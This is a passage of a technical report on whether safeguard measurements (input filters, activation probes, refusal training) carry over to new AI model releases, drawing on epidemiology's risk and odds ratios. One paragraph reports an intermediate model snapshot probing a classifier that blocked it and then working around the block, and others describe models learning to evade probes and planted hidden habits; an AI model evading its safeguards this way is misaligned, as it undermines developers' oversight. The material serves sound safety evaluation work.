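Most of the predictions in the last section kept the risk ratio constant, but a filter can have "the same effect" on a new model in other senses. It could lower the failure rate by the same number of percentage points, or change the odds of failure by the same factor. The three assumptions give very different predictions when the new model fails much more or much less often than the old one.

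### Four meanings of "the same effect"

Let $u$ and $p$ again be the unprotected and protected failure rates. The table applies four measures to one pair of results from Anthropic's coding tests. Opus 4.8 failed in 17.44% of attempts without probes and 4.11% with them, and Opus 5 failed in 0.41% without them. (Opus 4.8 ran without extended thinking and Opus 5 could use it, so more changed here than the release. The example only needs a wide gap.)

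| Measure | Formula | Value on Opus 4.8 | Predicted protected rate on Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | $u-p$ | 13.3 points | −12.9% |
| Risk ratio | $p/u$ | 0.236 | 0.10% |
| Ratio of safe outcomes | $(1-p)/(1-u)$ | 1.161 | −15.7% |
| Odds ratio | $\frac{p/(1-p)}{u/(1-u)}$ | 0.203 | 0.08% |

The odds of failure are the number of failures per safe outcome, so a failure rate of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25.

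The measured failure rate was 0.18%, equivalent to about 14 successful attacks in 8,000 attempts. A constant risk difference predicts a negative failure rate, and a constant ratio of safe outcomes predicts that 115.7% of attempts are safe, both of which are impossible. For the same number of attempts, a constant risk ratio predicts about 8 successful attacks and a constant odds ratio about 7, which are too close to tell apart here. When failures are rare, the odds of failure almost equal the failure rate, so the two measures are nearly the same.

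When the unprotected rate changes, usually at most one of the four measures can stay constant. *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from trials of blood pressure drugs. The drugs cut the five-year risk of stroke from 1.5% to 0.9% among patients with mildly raised blood pressure, and from 20% to 12% in a higher-risk group. The risk ratio is 0.6 in both groups, but the risk difference is 0.6 percentage points in the first and 8 percentage points in the second.

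Choosing a measure therefore means making an assumption about how the treatment works. Ung, VanderWeele and Dahabreh (2024), in *Generalizing and transporting causal inferences from randomized trials*, make this explicit for trials where taking part changes patients' outcomes, for example through closer follow-up. To carry a drug's effect over to ordinary care, they assume either that taking part doesn't change the drug's absolute effect or that it doesn't change the relative effect. They treat these as separate assumptions, each needing support from background knowledge.

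### Counting the living or the dead

In "Shall We Count the Living or the Dead?" (1958), the physician and biostatistician Mindel Sheps proposed choosing the measure whose denominator is the "persons who could have been affected". A polio vaccine can help only people who would otherwise get polio, so the natural measure is the share of those cases that it prevents, which is one minus the risk ratio. Smoking can kill only people who would otherwise survive, so the natural measure is the share of those people that it kills, which is one minus the survival ratio. Huitfeldt explains in *Mindel C. Sheps* (2022) that this reading requires that the treatment never works in reverse, so the vaccine must not give anyone polio.

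Like the vaccine, a filter can prevent only failures that would otherwise happen, so the risk ratio is the right measure for it under Sheps's rule. The ratio of safe outcomes would instead suit something that causes failures, such as a customer's fine-tuning that makes a model comply with a fixed share of the requests it used to refuse.

The rule also answers two old objections from statisticians, that risk ratios can predict probabilities above 100% and that the result depends on whether one counts deaths or survivors. A treatment that only helps has a risk ratio between 0 and 1, so multiplying a failure rate by it always gives a rate between 0 and 100%. The same is true of multiplying a survival rate by the survival ratio for a treatment that only harms.

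Colnet and colleagues illustrate the harmful case with Russian roulette. Each player has a one in six chance of being shot, but being shot doesn't change the outcome for players who would have died of something else during the study. The game therefore raises the death rate by 15 percentage points in a group where 10% would have died anyway, but by only 5 points in a group where 70% would have. In both groups, the survival rate is five sixths of what it would have been without the game.

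Huitfeldt proposes a mechanism that could keep such a ratio constant. Suppose a hidden "switch" determines whether a treatment works in a given person. For example, a vaccine might protect completely against one strain of a virus and not at all against another. If the susceptible strain is equally common in two groups and unrelated to their baseline risk, the vaccine has the same risk ratio in both. For a filter, the switch is whatever makes an attack recognisable. *Shall we count the living or the dead?* (Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues, 2021) uses causal models to work out when Sheps's preferred measure stays stable.

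The weak point is the condition that the switch is unrelated to baseline risk. An attack disguised well enough to fool a better-trained model may also fool the filter. If so, as models improve, the filter would miss a growing share of the attacks that still fool them, and the risk ratio would rise. It rose from 0.24 for Opus 4.8 to 0.44 for Opus 5, although the difference between 8 and 14 successful attacks is only about two standard errors, even if the attempts are independent. Huitfeldt also accepts that epidemiologists should be wary of assuming that a single kind of switch explains the whole effect.

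### Safeguards that change the model's disposition

Unlike a filter, refusal training reduces the model's general tendency to comply with harmful requests. The effect may be largest for borderline requests and smallest for those the model would almost certainly have refused or accepted without the training.

Wang, Boissel and Nony (2009), in *Revisiting the relationship between baseline risk and risk under treatment*, analyse a drug of this kind. They assume that the risk $R$ of a bad outcome depends on some underlying quantity $E$ through a logistic curve:

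$$\ln\frac{R}{1-R}=\beta_0+\beta_1E.$$

If the drug changes $E$ by a fixed amount $\Delta$, it adds $\beta_1\Delta$ to the log odds of every patient. The odds ratio is then $e^{\beta_1\Delta}$, whatever the baseline risk. If refusal training works this way with an odds ratio of 0.2, it lowers a failure rate from 10% to 2.2%, from 50% to 16.7%, or from 90% to 64.3%. The share of failures that remains is 22% at the lowest of these baselines and 71% at the highest.

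Wang and colleagues warn that their result depends strongly on the assumed curve. The same issue is central to a dispute among medical statisticians. Doi, Furuya-Kanamori and colleagues (2020), in *Questionable utility of the relative risk in clinical research*, want researchers to replace the risk ratio with the odds ratio. In 140,620 trials, they found no association between the odds ratio and how common the outcome was, whereas the risk ratio moved towards 1 as the outcome became more common. Xiao and colleagues (2021) reply that the argument is circular, because it assumes a model with a constant odds ratio and then shows that the ratio is constant under that model. They also report that odds ratios are not portable in practice. Doi and colleagues also pooled trials of many different treatments, so the lack of an overall association doesn't show that any one treatment keeps the same odds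 ratio when the baseline risk changes.

Anthropic's coding tests can help decide between the two measures for probes, because some unprotected rates are high enough for the predictions to differ. Each row below takes the ratios from a test with a low unprotected rate and applies them to the same named model in a harder test. The harder test had thinking off for Sonnet 4.6 and used the stronger version of the attacker for the other models. All rates are percentages of attempts.

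| Model | Unprotected, easier test | Unprotected, harder test | Protected, constant risk ratio | Protected, constant odds ratio | Protected, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 12.7 | 45.3 | 10.6 | 14.9 | 8.7 |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.3 | 56.9 | 12.6 | 21.3 | 12.8 |
| Fable 5 | 9.7 | 86.9 | 21.7 | 60.4 | 34.1 |
| Opus 5 | 2.7 | 90.9 | 13.2 | 58.8 | 18.2 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3 | 19.5 | 5.8 | 6.7 | 15.8 |

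The risk ratio comes closer in four of the five rows, and for Fable 5 and Opus 5 the odds ratio is far off. For Sonnet 5, both predictions are much too low. These rows show how the probes' effect changes with the difficulty of the test, not from one release to the next. Also, an older model answered many of the requests sent to Fable 5 and Opus 5. Still, the rows favour Sheps's measure for a safeguard that catches attacks. They can't show which measure is better for refusal training, because Anthropic left it in place in both arms.

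### Totals that don't match their parts

Another drawback of the odds ratio is non-collapsibility. Its value for a whole group is not always a weighted average of its values for the parts, even when the experiment is perfectly fair.

Suppose a test has equal numbers of two kinds of attack. Refusal training lowers the success rate of the first kind from 90% to 50% and of the second from 50% to 10%.

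| | Unprotected (%) | Protected (%) | Risk difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First kind | 90 | 50 | 40 points | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| Second kind | 50 | 10 | 40 points | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Both together | 70 | 30 | 40 points | 0.43 | 0.18 |

The odds ratio is 0.11 for each kind of attack but 0.18 for the two together. This happens because the odds of an average rate differ from the average of the odds, not because of a fault in the test. (The risk difference is also equal for both kinds here, but that is a coincidence of the rates chosen.) Colnet and colleagues give a similar example with patients, in which the odds ratio is about 0.17 for women and for men but 0.26 overall.

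So even if refusal training had the same odds ratio for every kind of attack on every release, the overall odds ratio could change when the mix of attacks or their success rates changed. Boughdiri, Berenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for the Transportability of Population-Level Causal Measures*, show how to avoid this by applying the old effect separately to each kind of case at its new unprotected rate, converting the results into protected rates, and then averaging them. If the two kinds of attack succeed 50% and 10% of the time on the new release, an odds ratio of 1/9 gives protected rates of 10% and 1.2%, or 5.6% on average. Applying the old release's overall odds ratio to the new overall unprotected rate of 30% would give 7.3%.

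The same procedure works for the other measures. It requires results for each kind of attack on the new release without the safeguard, which a developer has after running those tests. An outsider who sees only the totals can't use the procedure.

### The case for the risk difference

The risk difference is the simplest measure to average, because each kind of attack counts in proportion to its share of the test. Colnet and colleagues argue that it is also easier to carry over to a new population, because the analyst has to adjust only for traits that both change the effect and differ in frequency between the populations. With other measures, the analyst generally also has to adjust for traits that affect the outcome without treatment. In one of their simulations, six traits influenced a continuous outcome, and four of them differed between the populations. Adjusting for two traits was enough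 for the risk difference, while the other measures required adjusting for all four.

If longer prompts added 5 points to the failure rate both with and without a safeguard, for example, the result from Colnet and colleagues would let a developer ignore prompt length when carrying over the difference. But failure rates can't fall below zero, and they acknowledge that for such outcomes their result covers only baseline rates that leave room for the effect.

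They also note that the risk difference loses its advantage when the effect depends on the baseline, as in Russian roulette. The effect of a filter that stops a fixed share of failures also depends on the baseline. The risk difference therefore works best for models with nearly equal unprotected rates, such as two late snapshots, but all four measures give similar answers for those models anyway.

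### Near 0% and 100%

The precision of a risk ratio depends mainly on the number of failures, not the number of attempts. When failures are rare, its relative standard error is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_p}+\frac{1}{n_u}},$$

where $n_p$ and $n_u$ are the numbers of failures with and without the safeguard. With 300 and 1,000 failures, a risk ratio of 0.3 has a 95% interval of about 0.26 to 0.34. With 3 and 10, the interval runs from 0.08 to 1.09, so the safeguard might stop nearly everything or nothing. A saturated test, on which the old model almost never fails, puts the developer in the second position even after thousands of attempts.

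If no attack gets past the safeguard, the estimated risk ratio is zero, which predicts perfect protection on every later model. But zero successes in a test are compatible with an expected number of up to about 3. If 40 attacks succeeded without the safeguard, the true risk ratio could be as high as 3/40, or 0.075. On a later model where 20% of attempts succeed without the safeguard, 1.5% would then succeed with it. Doi and colleagues excluded trials in which either group had no events, so they did not test how the measures behave in this case.

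Small side effects also matter more when the failure rate is low. Wang and colleagues find that a drug with a benefit and a separate harm can hurt patients whose baseline risk is low. Suppose a filter leaves 30% of failures but causes new ones in 0.1% of attempts, perhaps by interrupting an agent halfway through a task. It would lower one model's failure rate from 10% to 3.1% but raise a second model's from 0.1% to 0.13%. The first model's risk ratio of 0.31 would be badly wrong for the second, whose ratio is 1.3.

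Rates near 100% are a particular problem when the safeguard is refusal training, because the unprotected arm is a helpful-only model that may comply with almost everything. Suppose the old helpful-only model complies with 99% of harmful requests and the fully trained one with 5%. If the next helpful-only model complies with 99.5%, a constant odds ratio predicts a protected rate of 9.6%, almost twice the old one, while a constant risk ratio predicts 5.03%. The half-point rise in the helpful-only rate could easily be chance, since in 1,000 attempts it is the difference between 10 refusals and 5.

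Counting scenarios instead of attempts can also create a ceiling. Suppose a safeguard cuts the number of successful attempts to 30% of what it was, and an attacker gets 200 independent attempts at each scenario. If the success rate per attempt falls from 0.1% to 0.03%, the share of scenarios in which the attacker succeeds at least once falls from 18% to 6%, a risk ratio of 0.32. If the rate per attempt falls from 10% to 3%, the attacker still succeeds at least once in 99.8% of scenarios, so the risk ratio is almost exactly 1. A developer who carried over the ratio for scenarios would conclude that the safeguard had stopped working.

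Whether a prediction error matters depends on the decision. For Opus 5, the protected rate predicted from the risk ratio was 0.10% and the measured rate was 0.18%, so nearly twice as many attacks succeeded as predicted. The absolute difference is 0.08 percentage points, or about 800 extra successes per million attempts. If the limit were 1%, the developer would release the model on either figure. If it were 0.15%, a developer relying on the prediction would release a model whose measured rate was over the limit.

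## Whether it is still the same safeguard

Carrying over a risk ratio only makes sense if the new release has the same safeguard that the developer tested on the old one. A filter that reads users' requests easily meets this condition, because the same program classifies the same text the same way. But a probe reads the model's internal activity, and refusal training is part of the model, so a new release changes these safeguards too. Even an unchanged filter can have a different risk ratio on a new model.

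### An unchanged filter with a different risk ratio

An attack on a filtered model succeeds only if the filter lets it through and the model then fails. For attack $i$, let $q_i$ be the chance of getting past the filter and $f_i$ the chance that the model fails on an attack that reaches it. The protected failure rate for that attack is $q_i f_i$. Over a list of $n$ attacks,

$$u=\frac1n\sum_i f_i,\qquad p=\frac1n\sum_i q_i f_i,\qquad \frac{p}{u}=\frac{\sum_i q_i f_i}{\sum_i f_i}.$$

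The risk ratio is therefore the average chance of getting past the filter, with each attack weighted by how often the model fails on it. An unchanged filter keeps every $q_i$ the same on the new release, but the weights change if the new model fails on a different mix of attacks. Let $g_i=f_i'/f_i$ be the share of the old failures on attack $i$ that remain on the new model. Then

$$\frac{p'}{u'}-\frac{p}{u}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(q_i,g_i)}{\bar g},$$

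where the covariance and the mean $\bar g$ weight each attack by $f_i$. If the new model improves evenly, $g_i$ is the same for every attack, the covariance is zero and the risk ratio stays constant whatever the filter misses. No other pattern of improvement guarantees this.

The next table has two equally common classes of attack. The filter stops 90% of the first class and 10% of the second. The new model fails a tenth as often as the old one on the first class and just as often on the second.

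| | Old model, no filter | Old model, filter | New model, no filter | New model, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First class | 20% | 2.0% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Second class | 4% | 3.6% | 4% | 3.6% |
| Average | 12% | 2.8% | 3% | 1.9% |

The unprotected rate falls to a quarter of what it was. The common-arm design predicts that the protected rate will fall by the same proportion, to 0.7%, but the true rate is 1.9%. The risk ratio rises from 0.23 to 0.63 because most of the remaining failures come from attacks that the filter was never good at stopping.

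Scaling can also overestimate the protected rate. If the new model had improved tenfold on the second class and not on the first, scaling would predict 2.4%, twice the true 1.2%. The first case seems more likely when a developer trains the model and the filter on similar attacks. In 2025, Anthropic said it was protecting its browser agent by training Claude to resist instructions hidden in simulated web pages and by improving the classifiers that look for such instructions. If both efforts use the same known attacks, the model will improve most on the attacks the filter already catches.

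### Using the filter's stored decisions

A developer who has the filter's result for each attack can avoid this error without a protected run. Suppose there are 1,000 attacks in each class, and the filter blocked 900 of the first class and 100 of the second. The new model, tested without the filter, fails on 20 of the first class and 40 of the second. The developer looks up those 60 attacks in the filter's results and finds that about 2 of the 20 and 36 of the 40 got past it. That makes 38 failures in 2,000 attempts, or 1.9%.

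The estimate is $\frac1n\sum_i q_i f_i'$, with $q_i$ from the filter's records and $f_i'$ from the new test. If the filter always gives the same verdict on the same text, this is as precise as a protected run of the same size. The class averages alone would also give 1.9% here, but using them assumes that, within each class, the attacks that succeed against the new model are no more likely than the others to get past the filter. Looking up the filter's result for each attack makes that assumption unnecessary.

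The method fails if the filter does something other than block. Anthropic's browser classifiers "adjust Claude's behavior when they identify an attack", so a flagged attack can still succeed. The protected rate for attack $i$ is then

$$q_i f_i'+(1-q_i)\,h_i',$$

where $h_i'$ is the chance that the new model fails despite the adjustment. Only a run with the filter on can measure it. (When flagged requests go to an older model instead, $h_i'$ is that model's failure rate, which the developer may already know.)

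The filter must also receive the same text as before for its old decisions to apply. An injection filter checks the files and web pages that an agent opens, and a new model may open different ones. If it does, the developer has to run the filter again on the new material. The old decisions also don't cover attackers who change their approach after being blocked.

### Filters that read what the model writes

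An output filter checks the model's answers, or the commands an agent is about to run. Its decisions on the old model's outputs can't be reused, because the new model writes different text. If $m_i$ is the chance that the filter misses a harmful answer to attack $i$, the protected rate for that attack is $f_i m_i$. A new model can change both factors.

Opus 5 is an example of how the second factor might change. Anthropic found that the model explained its refusals at greater length than Opus 4.8, sometimes revealing too much. For example, when a user asked for help coordinating fake social media posts, it declined, but its explanation could have helped the user anticipate how platforms detect such posts. An output filter trained on answers that openly comply could miss harmful detail inside a refusal.

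In an invented case, the old model gives a harmful answer in 5% of attempts and the filter misses a fifth of them, so the protected rate, the share of attempts in which a harmful answer gets through, is 1%. The new model gives a harmful answer in only 2% of attempts, but half of those are over-informative refusals, which the filter never catches. If the filter still misses a fifth of the rest, the protected rate rises to 1.2%. Scaling the old protected rate by the drop in harmful answers would have given 0.4%.

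The developer can catch this by saving the new model's answers from the unprotected run and passing them through the filter afterwards. That works for single answers but not always for agents, because an agent may try another approach after a block, and a transcript from an unprotected run doesn't include that second attempt. Anthropic's internal monitoring found an example of an agent working around a block in an intermediate snapshot of Opus 5. After a classifier wrongly blocked one of its code changes, the snapshot ran the classifier to find out what had triggered the block, then worked around it.

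Auto mode, Anthropic's strongest protection for browser agents, uses both kinds of filter. Probes check incoming material, and a classifier checks outgoing actions. Together they cut the share of successful attempts against Opus 5 from 3.70% to zero. Anthropic gives only the combined result, so outsiders can't tell how much each filter contributed or how much the result depends on how Opus 5 writes commands.

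### Probes on a new model

A probe is usually a simple formula applied to a model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it reads. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold. The same text produces different activations in a new model, so an attack's chance of getting past the probe, $q_i$, can change even if the probe stays the same.

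Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, kept probes fixed while updating the models they monitored. The probes mostly kept working after quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, but fine-tuning often made them unreliable. Probes for private information degraded most, while those for refusal and compliance were fairly stable. Duan recommends rechecking probes after any fine-tuning.

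Tsatsos (2026) reports more encouraging results in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. Tsatsos trained probes to recognise unsafe prompts on four base models, which had not yet had chat training, and then ran the probes unchanged on distilled versions. DeepSeek had made these by training the same base models on a stronger model's reasoning. The table gives each probe's AUC, the chance that it scores a random unsafe prompt higher than a random safe one. Guessing gives 0.5.

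| Base model | AUC on base model | AUC on distilled model | AUC after refitting | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 35° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 31° |

The last column shows how far the direction that separates unsafe from safe prompts had turned. The AUC hardly changed despite turns of 30 to 35 degrees. The probes also kept working on the versions that the models' own developers had trained to follow instructions.

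However, a probe can stop a different share of attacks on the new model even if its AUC stays the same. AUC measures only how well the probe ranks unsafe prompts above safe ones, and the share it blocks also depends on the threshold. For example, suppose scores are normally distributed with a mean of 1 for unsafe prompts, a mean of −1 for safe ones, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. If the probe blocks anything above 0, it misses 16% of unsafe prompts and its AUC is 0.92. If every score is half a point lower on the new model, the AUC is still 0.92, but the same threshold misses 31% of unsafe prompts, nearly twice as many.

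Tsatsos found a similar shift in the opposite direction. The probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts on the base models, and 38% to 68% on the distilled models. A developer who reuses a probe should therefore at least reset its threshold.

A probe trained on one model can't be used unchanged on a model from a different family, because the two models' activations may not have the same number of values. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, ran 600 ordinary sentences through both models, found the rotation that best aligned the two sets of activations, and applied it to the probe. On several tasks where the label depends only on the input, such as whether a prompt is unsafe, the transferred probes kept 94% to 99.5% of a newly trained probe's advantage over guessing.

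Probes moved from another model did worse when the label depended on what the new model would do. One probe predicted whether the model would change its answer to agree with a biased user. It had an AUC of 0.82 when trained on the new model and 0.62 when moved from another. The models often differed in which prompts swayed them, so the old labels were partly wrong for the new model. A probe that detects hidden instructions in a document should therefore be easier to carry over than one that detects whether the model is about to obey them.

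The gap between moved and newly trained probes also widened under attack. When an attacker had 20 tries at adding text to evade detection, the moved probe caught 50% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 83% for a probe trained on the new model. The moved probe therefore let through about three times as many attacks. Alpman and Altun think retraining takes few resources and is usually preferable if the developer still has the labelled examples.

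Retraining the probe matters even more if the developer has used it to train the model. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a model trained against a fixed probe learned to evade it. When the experimenters kept refitting the probe during training, its direction turned by up to about 90 degrees. The harmful content was still detectable, but along a different direction from the one the original probe measured.

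A refitted probe is a new version of the safeguard with its own miss rate. The developer can measure that rate during the unprotected run by recording the probe's alarms without acting on them. If a second filter follows the probe, both need checking. On Opus 5, a probe screens all traffic for cyberattacks and sends anything suspicious to a separate classifier, which never receives the attacks the probe misses. Suppose the classifier blocks 95% of the attacks it receives. If the probe catches 80% of attacks instead of 98%, the share that gets through rises from 7% to 24%. About three times as many coding attacks as predicted succeeded against Mythos 5 with its probes on, and poorly fitted probes are one possible reason.

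### Vectors that steer the model

A steering vector is a list of numbers that a developer adds to a model's activations to change its behaviour, for example to make it refuse more often. These vectors sometimes work on related models. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), vectors that improved one model's mathematics usually produced some of the same gain in other models built from the same base. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) swapped safety vectors between two sizes of Qwen2.5, and each model became safer with the other's vector. The smaller model did better with the larger one's vector than with its own.

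These models were close relatives, and the vectors needed no conversion. In early experiments, Alpman and Altun also wrote rotated activations into a new model, but the results failed the criteria they had set in advance. The contrast with their probes is unsurprising. Joshi and colleagues warn that being able to read a concept from activations doesn't show that changing those activations will change behaviour. A developer that moves a steering vector to a new release should therefore test its effect on the model's behaviour, not just whether a probe can still find the same direction.

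### Repeating safety training on a new base

A developer may repeat the same safety training procedure for each release, but each time it produces a new set of weights on a new base model. In experimental terms, this is a new version of the treatment. The unprotected arm is also new, because the developer needs another helpful-only model for the comparison.

The parts of a model that produce refusals can change even within one training run. *SafeEvo* (2026) traced these parts in Llama-3-8B and found a similarity of only about 0.60 between those in the base model and those in versions a few steps into safety training. As with the rotated probes, a change inside the model doesn't prove that the effect on behaviour has changed, but it gives no reason to assume that the effect has stayed the same.

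Refusal rates can change unevenly from one model to the next. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 both refused about 89% of malicious requests in Anthropic's coding test. But in the computer-use test, the refusal rate rose from 81.7% to 93.8%, so the share of malicious requests that got through fell by about two thirds. Without results from helpful-only models on the same tests, outsiders can't tell how much of either result comes from safety training.

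### Adding the old weight changes to the new model

A developer could instead carry over the training itself. Subtracting a model's weights before fine-tuning from its weights afterward gives the exact change that training made. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, took this change from one version of a model and added it to the next version's base model, without further training. The table shows the results, in percentages, when they moved Meta's chat training from Llama 3.0 to Llama 3.1.

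| Test | Llama 3.1 base | With 3.0's changes | With its own training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 36.4 | 83.3 | 80.5 |
| School mathematics | 56.6 | 79.8 | 86.5 |
| Competition mathematics | 19.3 | 29.9 | 50.3 |

The same weight changes produced all of the usual gain in following instructions but only about a third of the usual gain in competition mathematics. These are not safety tests, and because the gains varied so much, good scores on one skill are weak evidence that refusals also carried over.

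The two versions must also be similar. Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with successive checkpoints of the model OLMo 2. The fourth checkpoint scored 64.5% on school mathematics before fine-tuning and 75.7% after its own fine-tuning. When they instead added the changes learned on the fifth checkpoint, it scored 72.9%, but with those learned on the first it scored 27.5%, far below its score before fine-tuning.

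In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) measured behaviour as well as knowledge, which makes their results more relevant to safety. They trained base models on invented documents describing an AI with a hidden habit, such as promoting itself, and added the resulting weight changes to the finished chat models. The chat models accepted the companies and people invented for the documents as real, with belief scores of about 98%. But the habit was weaker than in chat models trained directly on the documents. The added changes raised the habit score above the untouched model's by about four fifths as much as direct training did on Qwen3-14B, and by only a third as much on Llama-3.3-70B.

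A model that describes the safety policy perfectly but follows it less often could mislead a developer that moved safety training this way. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025), which proposes another way to move fine-tuning between versions, also recommends continued monitoring and validation afterwards.

### Safety training that other training follows

Sometimes a model is trained further after its safety training, as when a customer fine-tunes a released model. According to *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), models can lose their safety training even if the later data is harmless, though methods designed to prevent forgetting help. *SafeGene* (2026) found that fine-tuning for ordinary tasks often raised attack success rates in five model families. Adding a reusable set of safety weights afterwards lowered the average rate in every family.

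Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, expected the same kind of loss and didn't find it. The study used 144 simulated tasks in which an agent can do damage by acting carelessly on a legitimate request, such as guessing a patient's new dose. Plaut trained four models to be safer, trained them again to be more helpful, and calculated

$$\text{persistence}=\frac{\text{Safety}(S,H)-\text{Safety}(H)}{\text{Safety}(S)-\text{Safety}(H)},$$

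where $S$ means safety training, $H$ means helpfulness training, and $S,H$ means one after the other. A value of 1 means that the later training took nothing away, and 0 means that it undid everything. The average was 0.84, with individual results from 0.64 to 1.05. Helpfulness gains, by contrast, almost disappeared after later safety training.

All four models were small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and Plaut used one training method and one benchmark. The helpfulness training may also have been weak, which Plaut doubts but has not ruled out. The result still shows that fading isn't inevitable. It doesn't directly contradict the earlier studies, because most of them tested whether a chat model refuses harmful requests, while most of Plaut's tasks require care rather than refusal.

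A safety-trained model may get worse for reasons other than its safety training wearing off. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) tested several ways of making models less likely to follow cues in a prompt, then fine-tuned the models on harmless data. On Gemma models, the methods seemed to lose 19% to 45% of their improvement. But the original model, without this training, also followed cues more often after the same fine-tuning. Subtracting that increase brought the loss close to zero for every method on Gemma.

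The distinction matters for scaling. In both rows below, the protected failure rate rises from 10% to 20% after later training, so the safeguard appears to have lost a third of its original 30-point improvement.

| | Unprotected rate | Protected rate | Effect, in points | Protected rate predicted by scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models get worse | 40% to 50% | 10% to 20% | 30 to 30 | 12.5% |
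| Safety training fades | 40% to 40% | 10% to 20% | 30 to 20 | 10% |

In the first row, the effect in percentage points is unchanged, as on Gemma. Scaling still predicts too low a rate, because it raises both rates in the same proportion. In the second row, testing the unprotected arm does not reveal the problem, because that arm never had any safety training to lose.

This is why the common-arm design of Parikh and colleagues rules out fading effects. A developer that repeats its full safety training for every release has less reason to worry about fading, but must treat each round as a new version of the safeguard. A developer that does the safety training once and then trains the model further needs to test the protected model to find out how much of the effect has survived.

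### Same filter, different policy

A developer can also change what a safeguard is supposed to stop. For example, when Anthropic let Opus 5's users search source code for vulnerabilities, it kept blocking the same kind of search in compiled programs, where attackers are more likely to need it.

If the filter is changed to allow source-code searches, its measured effectiveness depends on whether the grader still counts them as harmful. Suppose these searches account for a fifth of the failures without a filter, and the old filter stopped 90% of each kind of failure. If the grader still counts the searches as harmful, the risk ratio rises from 0.10 to 0.28. If the grader follows the new policy and ignores them, the ratio stays at 0.10. Comparing results graded under different policies would mix a change in the rules with a change in performance. The developer can avoid this by regrading the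 old transcripts under the new policy.

The policy can even differ between users of the same model. Anthropic lifts some of Opus 5's blocks for security professionals it has approved, so a failure rate measured with an ordinary account doesn't apply to their accounts.

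## What the shortcut saves and how to check it

Scaling the old results only saves a developer from testing the new release with its safeguard on. Users will get the release in that configuration, so skipping the test makes sense only if it is expensive. Automated tests usually aren't expensive, and although tests that need human attackers are, their old results rarely contain enough failures to scale from.

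### The price of the missing run

Some researchers publish what their evaluations cost. *ORBIT* (2026) tests the safety of systems of several AI agents, *SecProbe* (2026) tests coding agents on security flaws, and *Risky-Bench* (2026) tests agents that help with everyday tasks.

| Test | Runs | Cost | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ORBIT*, coding task with a monitor | 50 | $40.76 | $0.82 |
| *SecProbe*, nine models in two harnesses | 6,354 | about $5,000 | $0.79 |
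| *Risky-Bench*, cheapest agents | about 1,000 | $50 | $0.05 |
| *Risky-Bench*, most expensive agent | about 1,000 | $500 | $0.50 |

The first row is the closest to a protected arm, because a small second model monitored the agent while it worked. The *SecProbe* figure is the budgeted amount rather than actual spending. One arm of Anthropic's coding test has 8,000 attempts, which would cost between $400 and $6,500 at these prices. Anthropic's scenarios may be longer or shorter than these, and an adaptive attacker also needs computing time. Even so, the cost is small for a company that launches a frontier model every few weeks.

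Human testers cost far more than automated tests. *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026) compares the two on 108 scenarios for a chat agent. The automated run took 12 minutes and cost $0.17 in model calls, while a human evaluator would need an estimated 27 hours, or $540 at $20 an hour. That wasn't a safety test, and specialists in breaking safeguards presumably charge more. For Opus 5, Anthropic had Trajectory Labs attack the cybersecurity safeguards for roughly 100 hours and 10a Labs for around 16. Anthropic gives no prices, but at an assumed $200 an hour, the two firms' combined time would cost about $23,000.

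The shortcut can't replace the testing by Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs. In its 100 hours, Trajectory Labs completed one of the example tasks, using prompts tailored to that task, and 10a Labs completed none. One success is compatible with an expected number of successes from 0.03 to 5.6, a range too wide to give a usable risk ratio for the next release. The testers were also looking for unknown ways around the safeguards, which multiplying old rates can't find.

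In a human uplift trial, each extra condition needs its own group of participants, so dropping the protected group would save a lot. But the outcome is usually a score, and participants score some points even without AI, so the developer would have to scale the uplift instead of the score. The ratio for doing that would have to come from past trials, and it can be calculated from very few of them.

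For refusal training, the shortcut omits the test of the protected model, which is the easier one to run. The developer already has the protected model because it is the finished product, while the unprotected arm requires a separate helpful-only version. Testing only the protected model would take less work.

### What scaling gains in precision

Scaling can also reduce random error. In relative terms, the variance formula from the coupon example says that the squared errors of the source effect $\tau$ and the temporal ratio $\rho$ add up to that of the transported effect $\tau'$, provided the two errors are independent:

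$$\frac{V_{\tau'}}{\tau'^2}\approx\frac{V_\tau}{\tau^2}+\frac{V_\rho}{\rho^2}.$$

For the step from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 in the coding test with thinking on, the source effect of 4.94 points has a relative error of 6.6%. The temporal ratio of 0.080 has a relative error of 15.4%, mostly because Opus 5 failed only about 45 times without probes. The combined relative error is 16.8%.

The two errors aren't independent, though, because the unprotected Opus 4.8 run contributes to both. If that run has too many failures by chance, the source effect comes out too high and the ratio too low, so the errors partly cancel. In the shop, the errors reinforced each other because the shared arm was the one subtracted. Parikh and colleagues derive the extra covariance term for such cases. Including it lowers the relative error to about 15%, which gives a transported effect of 0.39 ± 0.06 points.

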